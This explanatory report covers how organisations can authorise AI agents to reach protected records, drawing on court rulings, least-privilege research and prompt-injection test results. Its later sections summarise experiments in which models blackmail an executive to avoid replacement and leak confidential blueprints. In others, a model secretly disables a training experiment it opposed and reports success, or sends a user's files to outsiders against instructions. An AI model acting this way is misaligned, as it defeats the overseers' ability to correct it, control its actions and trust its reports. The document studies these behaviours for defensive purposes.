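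Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its browser, Comet, was shopping for a real person. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated the objection afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself through the browser's "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

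Amazon could rely on a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a district court in California applied that rule to AI agents and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". No court had previously applied the rule to AI agents, according to *Authorized by the user, blocked by the platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day.

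The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, which means a person. The Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the panel had to decide which person was using it. Comet runs on the customer's computer, where the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel concluded that the customer gains access to Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

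Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which chooses its own steps and does much more than an ordinary browser. That argument has some force, since a customer who asks for batteries doesn't choose which pages to open. Smith replied in part that the statute is mainly criminal, so courts read its ambiguities against liability, and that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in.

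The ruling supports the tool view only narrowly, because the panel limited it to the meaning of "access" in this statute and its California counterpart, on the facts before it. The panel left open whether a different record might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

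Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on September 10 the court left the panel's ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That could matter a good deal because the panel relied on a particular account of what those servers do. The amended complaint returned the dispute to the district court, with no injunction against Perplexity in force.

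Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20, citing security, privacy and transparency. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. According to Constantin, Muse's users now see a popup saying that access by an unauthorized agent violates terms that Amazon's customers have accepted.

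Perplexity's victory does little to help an adviser or a nurse. Amazon's customers use their own accounts, while an adviser opens other people's records and has access only for the job. The university can forbid staff to lend that access and discipline those who do, regardless of what the hacking statute allows. It also wouldn't help a nurse that the agent company's servers never contact the hospital's, because screenshots of a chart are patient information too.

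For protected records, then, the owner's objection should be decisive, because the university or hospital is responsible for any disclosure. The case for letting owners decide is weaker in shopping. Amazon sells AI agents of its own, and a rule that lets it identify rival agents also lets it exclude them. Smith thought an injunction would impair consumer choice.

The dispute shows how much the third view depends on agents identifying themselves. An owner can cap an agent's access only if the owner's systems can recognise the agent. The Ninth Circuit's reading suggests that computer-crime law may not require an agent like Comet's to identify itself, so owners will have to rely on contracts, workplace rules and technical blocks.

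### "Low-risk tasks only" and what organisations already do

If followed literally, the agencies' advice would keep agents away from nearly every record that a role-based exception covers. The law restricts student aid files, patient charts and classified cables because they are sensitive. A university would not let an agent explain a registration hold, and a hospital would not let one prepare an insurance request.

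Many organisations already use agents in ways that go well beyond this advice. ASD's ACSC and its partners open their guidance by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". The Pentagon runs AI models on classified networks, and the University of Arizona's coaches use an agent that draws on student data. Critics can fairly object that advice so many organisations have already disregarded, including some within the governments that issued it, gives little help to a security officer who has to protect a system already in use.

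The rest of the guidance is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and credentials that an agent receives only when it needs them for a privileged task. An agent confined to trivial work would hardly need either. It is more plausible that the agencies want organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and the conclusion supports this reading. In it, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

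The agencies favour gradual expansion because, they argue, an agent's danger depends heavily on its permissions, and operators learn its weaknesses by watching it work. If the agent can only read a few unimportant files when it makes its early mistakes, the organisation can correct them easily. They want evaluation to continue throughout, so that an organisation can widen access when the agent performs well and withdraw it after failures. Designers or operators, not the agent, would decide which actions need human approval.

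A hospital could apply this to the agent that requests approval for back scans. The agent might start with invented patients in an isolated test system. It could then read the relevant notes for a few real patients and draft requests for a clerk to check. If it kept to the relevant notes, the hospital might let it submit routine requests after a clerk approved them. If it began opening notes on unrelated care, the hospital would return it to the earlier stage.

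This plan works better for risk than for sensitivity. The hospital can limit the harm from a mistake by requiring approval or by keeping the agent from sending anything, but it can't make a patient's chart less sensitive. Moving from invented patients to real ones is therefore a large step, however carefully the hospital prepares.

The evidence for that step may also be poor. ASD's ACSC and its partners concede that evaluation methods for agents are immature and only partly capture real conditions, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation. They set no error rate or trial length that would justify wider access. A good record on harmless files doesn't show how an agent will behave once its files are valuable enough for outsiders to attack it.

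An organisation that expands access in stages will have less to undo than one that grants everything on the first day. Organisations that have already granted broad access can withdraw it, starting with the agents that use borrowed logins. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. A conventional report, for example, can list every student with a registration hold.

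## Whether an agent's need for a record can be set in advance

Narrow permissions work only if someone can say in advance what a task requires. Every role-based exception limits access by need, whether the standard is "legitimate educational interest," "minimum necessary" or "need to know." Lawmakers wrote these limits for people, who usually know why they need a file before they open it. The adviser's agent found out that it needed the aid file only after it had started the task.

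Some people also can't say in advance which records they will need. An auditor who follows one odd payment to the next doesn't know at the start which ledger will be the last. In 2025 and 2026, American courts heard a series of cases about government employees who wanted access to whole databases because they didn't yet know what they would need. The cases don't concern AI agents, but the arguments apply well to them.

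### The Privacy Act and the DOGE cases

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency needs a person's written consent to disclose a record that it can look up by that person's name or number, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Act Lawsuits and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)* (2025), one exception covers the agency's own "officers and employees" who need the record to perform their duties. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so presumably the employee it works for would have to need the record.

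President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on January 20, 2025, to modernize federal technology. By February, its staff had gained or sought access to Social Security, tax, payment and personnel databases, and unions and advocacy groups had begun to sue. The plaintiffs argued that nobody needs such broad access to improve efficiency, and the government replied that DOGE's broad mandate required it.

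The courts have said less about that disagreement than one might expect, because the Act lets people sue for damages over an intentional or willful disclosure but not for an order to stop it. Most plaintiffs therefore sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts block unlawful agency decisions, but only if the decision is final and the plaintiffs have no other adequate remedy.

### The library consultant

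The best-known defence of open-ended access comes from *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025), a decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Maryland. A judge in Maryland had issued a preliminary injunction barring the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) from giving DOGE staff access to personal records. On August 12, 2025, a Fourth Circuit panel vacated the injunction by two votes to one.

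Judge Richardson reasoned that what employees need depends on their duties, and that broader duties bring broader needs. He imagined a consultant hired to improve a local library. If the check-out counter is slow, she may need the borrower database. If the budget is short because of theft, she needs the accounts. She can't know which until she has looked around, so it makes no sense to require her to list the records before she starts. He wrote that demanding that DOGE staff explain their needs in advance was asking for something "just short of clairvoyance".

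The argument sounds just as good for an agent as for the consultant, but it takes the breadth of the duty as given. If need grows with the duty, an employer can widen access by writing a vaguer job description, and a university could do the same with a vaguer prompt. An agent told to "support advisers" would need nearly everything, while one told to explain registration holds would need very little.

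The comparison also shows only that the consultant must look around, not that she must see borrowers' names while she does. And Richardson conceded in a footnote that some of the justifications were fairly specific. One DOGE affiliate at the Treasury, whose project was to make sure that payments carried the right account symbols and category codes, had explained in advance that this required a review of source code and payment data.

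The panel held that the plaintiffs had to win on four separate issues and were unlikely to win on all of them. One of those issues was need, but the panel did not decide that the need exception covered DOGE's access. Richardson illustrated the reasoning with a plaintiff who has a 75% chance on each of five independent issues, and therefore only about a 24% chance overall. He wrote that a Privacy Act violation appeared difficult to establish, but expressly declined to settle any of the four issues with certainty.

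### The Social Security case

The full Fourth Circuit took up a similar dispute over Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the United States. The Supreme Court had already suspended the injunction in that case in June 2025, allowing DOGE staff to see the records "in order for those members to do their work". The Court did not explain which records they needed for what work.

On April 10, 2026, in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, nine of fifteen judges voted to vacate the injunction. Judge Heytens, who announced the result, rested only on the plaintiffs' failure to show irreparable harm, since a court could later award damages or order DOGE staff to destroy what they had taken. Six of the nine relied mainly on the Supreme Court's order but agreed about the harm. The ruling therefore leaves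 open whether the staff needed the records.

A different group of nine judges held that the plaintiffs could sue, and overruled the 2025 panel on that point and on its multiplication of probabilities. Heytens compared the case to a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor. The patient is injured even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office. The judges did not overrule the library comparison, which had never been a holding.

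Judge King, writing for the six dissenters, gave the strongest reply to that comparison. The Social Security Administration had long limited its own staff to the records they needed, and used anonymized data where it could. It applied those rules to employees upgrading technology and looking for fraud, the same work DOGE came to do. King found that the agency had never clearly explained why DOGE staff needed more. At most, its evidence suggested that the work might take longer without unrestricted access.

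The injunction didn't require anyone to know in advance which records would be needed, either. Once DOGE staff had been trained and vetted, they could see all the anonymized data. If that led them to a particular record they needed in identifiable form, the agency could give them that too. Similarly, the consultant could study how quickly the queue moves without learning who borrowed what.

King's argument is more convincing, though the two judges may be closer than their results suggest. Both accept that some needs emerge only during the work, but they disagree about what a person should be able to see before then. King's solution wouldn't work unchanged for every agent. An adviser's agent can't explain one student's hold from anonymized data, so it would need to see a few fields of the student's real record in the first stage.

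Later events strengthened King's case. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration admitted that DOGE staff had shared its data through an outside server, and that one of them had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group. The agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data, but it couldn't determine exactly what had gone to the server. The Maryland judge has since refused to rescind an order allowing the plaintiffs to seek evidence on whether DOGE flouted her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. A stated need is useful even after access is granted, because a reviewer can compare later activity with it.

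### What other courts have done

The government has also lost a case outright. In New York, Judge Denise Cote ruled on October 20, 2026, that OPM broke the law when it gave DOGE staff broad access to personnel records. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that the record did not support modernization as the reason for such "sweeping and expedited access". Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and represents the plaintiffs. By his account, OPM violated the Act's security requirements and its limits on disclosure between agencies, so the ruling may bear only indirectly on what an agency's own employees need.

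In EFF's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the unions asked Cote to stop OPM from disclosing records to its employees on the basis of a "need to be prepared" for future events. Organisations give agents broad standing permissions for roughly the same reason, because the agent might need a record one day and setting up access later is a nuisance. The plaintiffs also want the government to delete any copies that DOGE staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Cote has yet to decide on a remedy.

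Two rulings in Washington did not decide the question of need. In March 2026, a judge there ruled for the government on access to Treasury payment data, but only because the plaintiffs had not challenged a final agency action, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026). On March 31, another judge denied both sides summary judgment over Labor Department records because important facts were in dispute, according to Mealey's *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* explains that the unions' case over the Labor Department records depends largely on whether the DOGE staff were direct hires with a legitimate need.

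An organisation can copy the design from these cases, giving an agent limited access at first and adding particular records when a reason arises in the work. The cases don't provide a rule for how precisely the organisation must state the agent's need.

### A four-field question and 4,800 fields

The size of the problem depends on what the agent can reach at the start. Suppose an adviser has standing rights to the records of 400 students, with 12 fields in each, or 4,800 fields in total. The adviser asks an agent why one student can't register. The agent needs four fields to begin: the student's enrollment status, the registration date, whether there is a hold, and which office placed it. If the agent works through the adviser's login, it has access to 1,200 times as many fields as it needs to begin.

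That number is the product of 400, for the students, and 3, for the fields. The adviser names the student when asking the question, so the university can eliminate the factor of 400 in advance, cutting access from 4,800 fields to 12, without predicting how the agent will work. Only the factor of three depends on what the agent discovers.

The count treats all fields equally, but a family's income is far more sensitive than a registration date. The last factor of three may therefore account for most of what the student would want to keep private. By contrast, if the adviser asks which students have holds, the agent must check all 400 students but may need only one field from each.

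Now suppose the agent finds that the bursar placed the hold, and it needs the student's billing record to say why. That record makes up three of the eight fields it can't yet see. The university could have set up the system to respond in several ways:

| Response | Most the agent can reach | What the adviser does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 fields | Opens the billing record personally |
| Expand automatically to anything the adviser may see | 4,800 fields | Nothing |
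| Expand automatically, but only for this student | 12 fields | Nothing |
| Ask the adviser to approve the billing record | 7 fields | Answers one request |

Refusal does little harm here because the agent has already found which office to ask, and the adviser can finish the job in a minute. Refusal works badly for a task that runs overnight, when nobody is there to take over.

If the agent's access can expand automatically to all the adviser's rights, the original limit does almost nothing, because the agent decides what it needs. A prompt injection could then make it treat other students' records as necessary too. Limiting the expansion to one student's records removes most of that danger but still exposes the aid file.

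Requiring approval keeps access narrowest among the options that let the agent continue. But if the agent handles 30 such questions a day and half involve the bursar, the adviser will receive 15 nearly identical requests a day and will soon approve them without reading them. Approval would then limit access no more than automatic expansion does, while making extra work for the adviser.

The university could avoid this by making the common decision once. For example, it could allow the agent to open a student's billing record whenever the registration system shows a bursar's hold for that student. Zhou and Zhang describe this kind of adaptation, which a person authorizes in advance within set bounds, and suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions are met. The aid file could still require a fresh approval, since the agent needs it less often and its contents are more sensitive.

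Such a rule is safe only if the trigger comes from a source authorized to activate it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may send a report to an approved contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't add him to the approved list, even if the agent finds the document persuasive. By the same logic, the agent can open the billing record because of a hold code in the registration system, but not because of a sentence in a student's email.

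### How research systems narrow permissions

Researchers have built several kinds of system to enforce limits like these. They differ mainly in when the limit takes effect and who can change it.

Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy of fixed rules. In the adviser's case, the policy could allow a search of the registration system only if the student number matches the one in the request. Hidden text might lead the agent to try a different number, but the call would fail. Progent requires approval before anyone expands the policy, so if the agent discovered a bursar's hold, the case would normally fall under the last row of the table.

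Rules of this kind rely on an accurate account of what each tool does. If a tool called "student summary" also returns billing data, checking its name and the student number won't reveal that. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool can read and send, the recipients, and the changes it can make. Somebody would have to keep the contracts up to date, because a tool can begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

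With MiniScope, the agent proposes the steps it intends to take, and the system selects permissions that cover them. If the plan is to read the registration record and then the billing record, the agent gets seven fields at the start and needn't stop halfway. MiniScope also keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. It can interrupt people less often than a strict rule on each call would, but the permissions are only as narrow as the plan, so an agent that proposes to read all 12 fields gets access to all 12.

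Mandatory access control adds limits that an administrator sets for the whole organisation and that neither the user nor the agent can relax. SEAgent, a system of this type, represents the interactions between agents as a graph and looks for patterns that its policy covers. A university might use such a system to stop any agent from emailing an outside address after it has opened an aid file. That would protect students from an adviser who approves everything, but it would also block the rare legitimate case, such as sending aid documents to a university the student is moving to.

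The other approach restricts what the agent can do with information after reading it. CaMeL separates planning a task from processing data, and its interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on. Suppose the agent drafts an email that includes the student's unpaid balance, which policy allows only the adviser to receive. The interpreter can trace the figure to the billing record and block the email from going to anyone else. Fides does something similar with labels for how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of information is.

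Flow limits reduce the damage from a wrong guess about which records an agent needs by keeping the data from leaving the hospital, but they don't settle whether that need can be set in advance. HIPAA also limits internal use, so a hospital can't justify reading an irrelevant note by promising to keep it in-house. And if a vendor hosts the agent, the note has already left the hospital by the time the agent reads it.

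All four approaches can stop legitimate work, and an organisation has to weigh those failures and the approval requests against the security gained. That gain is harder to measure than it seems. Zhou and Zhang argue that tests should examine both what an agent did and what it could have done without authorization. An agent with a borrowed login might read only the four fields it needed in every trial, and so pass a test of what it did, while still having access to the other 4,796.

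The limits set by a correct policy can also fail to reach the service that enforces it. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this accurately but then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone. A delegation token that specifies only "read billing" fails in the same way.

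### Different plans need different authority

MiniScope's dependence on the plan reflects a deeper difficulty, which is that a task has no single set of required permissions. As Zhou and Zhang explain in their November 2026 survey, the permissions needed depend on how the agent does the task.

In their example, the report-writing assistant could either process approved records locally or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce an accurate and complete report, the second needs far more authority for the same result. Yet the second plan may need all of its permissions, so a system that trims unused permissions would remove none of them.

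They therefore want the agent to look for a suitable plan within its existing authority before it asks for more. In their notation, the aim is to find a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions already granted. If no plan can achieve the goal to that quality with only the permissions in G, the agent can request a specific additional permission, offer a less complete result or ask what the user wants.

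In the registration example, G contains four fields. A plan to report that "the bursar placed a hold" needs no others. A plan to give the unpaid amount needs seven, and one to explain the missing aid payment may need all 12. The first plan is good enough if the adviser only wants to know which office to call, but not if the student has to pay by Friday and doesn't know how much.

Whether the agent needs the billing record depends partly on q, which somebody has to choose. The Social Security case implicitly involved the same choice. The agency suggested that working with anonymized data could take longer, which matters only if a slower method isn't good enough. Someone has to decide how quickly and how well a job must be done before a court or a piece of software can determine what the job requires.

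Some plans are also hard to compare. One might read a sensitive aid file on the university's own servers, while another sends less sensitive registration data to a vendor. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system show such trade-offs rather than treat one plan as always better.

For needs that nobody can foresee, they propose staged authorization. The agent first gets permission for limited exploration, uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits its existing permissions, and requests separate approval for any further access. This closely resembles the arrangement the Maryland injunction allowed. Staged authorization relies on exploration requiring less access than the work itself. That is likely for a registration hold but doubtful for a doctor's agent that must read a whole chart to find out what matters.

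It would also be unwise to let the agent alone decide that no narrower plan exists. An agent that has read a malicious email may wrongly report that it has no alternative. Zhou and Zhang want approval screens to explain what extra access a request would give and whether there is a less intrusive option. For common tasks, the university could work out the narrower plans itself and have the software offer them.

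### Limiting reach through other agents

An agent may be able to bring about more than its permissions suggest, even if they are perfectly chosen. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes that organisations limit agents' autonomy as well as their privileges. "Autonomy" here means the combined reach of the agent and the other agents it can influence, not the number of steps it takes without supervision.

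Suppose the advising agent may read only registration data but can write to a shared file of case notes. A billing agent reads those notes and can also open every student's account. The advising agent could leave a note asking for a student's balance, and the billing agent might helpfully supply it. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find both sets reasonable.

Parisel's method draws a map of such connections. Agent U has a link to agent V if V can read something that U can write, or if the two can communicate directly, and if the potential effect is large enough. To measure that effect, the method arranges an organisation's resources in a tree and calculates how far apart two of them are. The basic distance is

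2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as zero. A multiplier between 1 and 2 then raises the figure for sensitive resources.

If the case notes belong to student services and the accounts to finance, they meet only at the top of the tree, so D is 0 and the distance is 0.5. A multiplier of 1.75 raises the distance to 0.875. If the same office held both, D would be 1 and the multiplied distance would be about 0.22. A university that set its threshold at 0.5 would therefore flag the link only if the records belonged to different offices. The advising agent's "effective autonomy" would then include the actions of the billing agent and of any agent further along the chain.

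This method finds arrangements that deserve attention, but Parisel notes that a link doesn't prove that any data has moved or that one agent can command another. The results also depend on the threshold the organisation chooses and how it draws the tree. A small university that keeps advising and billing in one office would get a lower score for the same two agents, although the student's balance would be just as private. Parisel presents the method as a complement to least privilege, which still has to govern each agent's own access.

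It may be most useful here when applied to approvals. Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve access for others. An organisation whose staff tire of answering 15 requests a day might give that job to a second agent. If the first agent can write anything that the second one reads, including the request itself, it can influence the decision about its own permissions.

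## Whether agents misuse the access they are given

An agent can do some harm even with well-chosen permissions. How much a university should worry depends on how often agents misuse their access, which varies a great deal with the cause of the misuse.

### Three kinds of misuse

Suppose an adviser's agent emails a student's aid file to somebody who shouldn't have it. An outsider may have hijacked the agent with instructions hidden in a message. The agent may have made an error, such as attaching the aid file when the adviser asked for the registration record. Or the agent may be misaligned and have sent the file to serve a goal of its own, against its instructions.

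| Kind of misuse | Human counterpart | What a tester would count |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | An employee whom a phishing email tricks | How often an outsider's instructions succeed |
| Error | A careless employee who opens or sends too much | Records opened or sent that the task didn't need |
| Misalignment | A malicious employee | Actions the agent took against its deployer's known wishes |

The student loses the same privacy whether the cause is hijacking, misalignment, or error. Limits on outgoing email help against the first two, while better instructions mainly help against error.

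The human counterparts are only approximate, especially for misalignment. A malicious employee usually wants money or revenge, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares a misaligned agent to an insider who sincerely holds a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such a person seems loyal, passes audits and does good work until an unusual situation arises. The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect an agent like this, but that is true by definition, because the survey defines these agents as ones that behave correctly under test. It does not show how many real agents fit the definition.

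### How often outsiders hijack agents

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the better models at resisting hijacking. The testers gave the agents ordinary office tasks and placed an attack in the material each agent read. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside for the purpose. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

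The specialists had written the new attacks for an office setting, but the attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems. A low score against old attacks was therefore weak evidence of how a model would do against an attacker who had prepared for it.

CAISI found that attackers also succeed more often when they repeat an attack. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Success rates varied widely between tasks. An attack meant to make the agent email out a user's largest files and then delete them succeeded much less often than most, but it would have done far more damage than one that sent a harmless message.

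Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, and newer models resist far more attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a competition with government institutes and several AI developers in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, 2026). Attackers had to hijack the agent without its user noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

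In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside material and 99.99% of direct attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The lower figure applies to an agent that reads records, because students, patients and outside clinics write much of what it reads. At that rate, about one hidden attack in 35 succeeds.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. The real figure is probably lower. The same calculation would put CAISI's 57% success rate at nearly 100% after 25 attempts, but it rose only to 80% because some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

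The choice of model still makes a large difference. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's December 2026 results, Google's newest Gemini models were among the hardest to hijack, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts. NIST had earlier found that DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into giving away users' login credentials than leading American models. But PromptArmor, a security vendor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it believes no other benchmark has broken. The benchmark uses realistic business tasks, and the attackers' goals include data theft.

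The 81% figure from 2025 and the 3% figure from 2026 come from different kinds of test, so they don't show a trend that will reach zero. The CAISI attackers were experts concentrating on one model, and OpenAI chose the attacks for its own test. The competition is better evidence of progress, since outsiders competing for prizes failed at least nine times in ten against every model. But a hospital can't predict how many hijackings to expect from the success rate per attempt alone, because the total also depends on how many people attack it. A hospital whose agent reads thousands of outside documents a day should assume that some attack will eventually work.

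### Errors and unnecessary reading

An agent can mishandle records even when no attacker is involved. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from forums and sites that programmers use. The reports are sorted into overlapping categories. The largest, with 1,566 reports, is overeagerness, which broadly means doing more than the user asked. Unauthorized access appears in 237 reports and misuse of credentials in 49. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 as severe, meaning they caused irreversible or critical harm.

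Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that read an extra page. The collection also doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it gives no error rate. It does suggest that users complain far more often about agents doing too much than about anything resembling theft.

For access rules, the most relevant error is opening a record the task didn't need. Hijacking tests don't count this error, because they measure whether the agent carried out an attacker's instruction. NIST looked at something closer to it when it searched records of past agent tests for cases in which an agent solved a task with information the testers hadn't meant it to use. Human reviewers confirmed each case NIST reported, though the search may have missed others. An agent that finds the answer to a programming exercise this way has behaved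 somewhat like a clerk who reads notes on unrelated care. But the answer to an exercise isn't private, and an agent may treat a patient's chart differently.

A hospital could measure the error directly by inventing 200 patients who need back scans, marking in advance which notes each insurance request requires, and counting the notes the agent opens and attaches. If five notes were relevant, and the agent opened 12 and attached three of those five, it would have read seven unnecessary notes and sent none of them. The hospital needs both counts under HIPAA, while under FERPA a university with a self-hosted agent would care mainly about the unnecessary records it sends.

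### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Much of the concern about misaligned agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, the kind of laboratory evidence that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model played "Alex", an agent that monitored the company's email and could send messages without human approval.

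In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. It then read emails saying that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 runs each, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. A few models rarely attempted it, including GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%.

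A second scenario is closer to the misuse of protected records. A military contractor gave Alex access to confidential blueprints, and somebody claiming to represent a rival company asked for them. The rival appeared to share Alex's assigned goal, while the contractor had moved away from it. Nobody was threatening to replace Alex. Every model leaked the documents in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three others. Alex had no proof that the request was genuine, so an outsider could have exploited the conflict by falsely claiming to share Alex's goal.

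The researchers designed these situations to make harm likely. They revised the prompts repeatedly until Claude models misbehaved, and they closed off the harmless options by implying, for example, that the other directors were out of reach and that honest argument had already failed. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, no model attempted blackmail, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, in a single run. Most advisers' agents will never have to choose between obeying the university and serving a rival goal, and without that choice these models almost always kept confidential documents private.

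Written rules did not reliably prevent misuse in the experiment. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information to outsiders. When both the threat and the conflict were present, these instructions reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% of runs and leaking from 96% to 75%. A hospital that relied on a similar instruction to keep charts private would have had little protection under those conditions.

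It is also unclear how well the rates would carry over to real workplaces. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This weakens the objection that models were playing along with an obvious fiction. But Anthropic acknowledges that what a model writes about its situation may not match the process that produces its actions. At the time, the company knew of no such misconduct in real use.

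### What newer models do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in newer models, again in fictional settings. In one setting, an AI company told an agent to run a training experiment the agent had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly disabled the experiment's main step, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

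Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. That is better than sabotage, but it would still be a problem in a records office, where an agent might report that it had released a file but be unable to get the file back.

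In a second scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of a startup founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, GPT-5.5 drafted a message to an investor that left out the payment, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. In another run, it found evidence of the fraud and sent facts from the founder's files to the lawyer handling the closure. It then warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

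Many people would approve of an employee who did what the agent did in the second run. But a hospital doesn't control an agent that sends charts to outsiders whenever it suspects wrongdoing, and some of the agent's suspicions will be mistaken. The two runs also point to opposite failures, so training a model to be more obedient might prevent the leak to the lawyer while making the concealment more likely.

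Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and tuned the scenarios on some models more than others, so they warn against ranking models on these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The results are best read as a list of what current agents can do under pressure. They can't show whether agents have become more trustworthy since 2025, because the scenarios differ.

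### Why cheating on a task is a different offence

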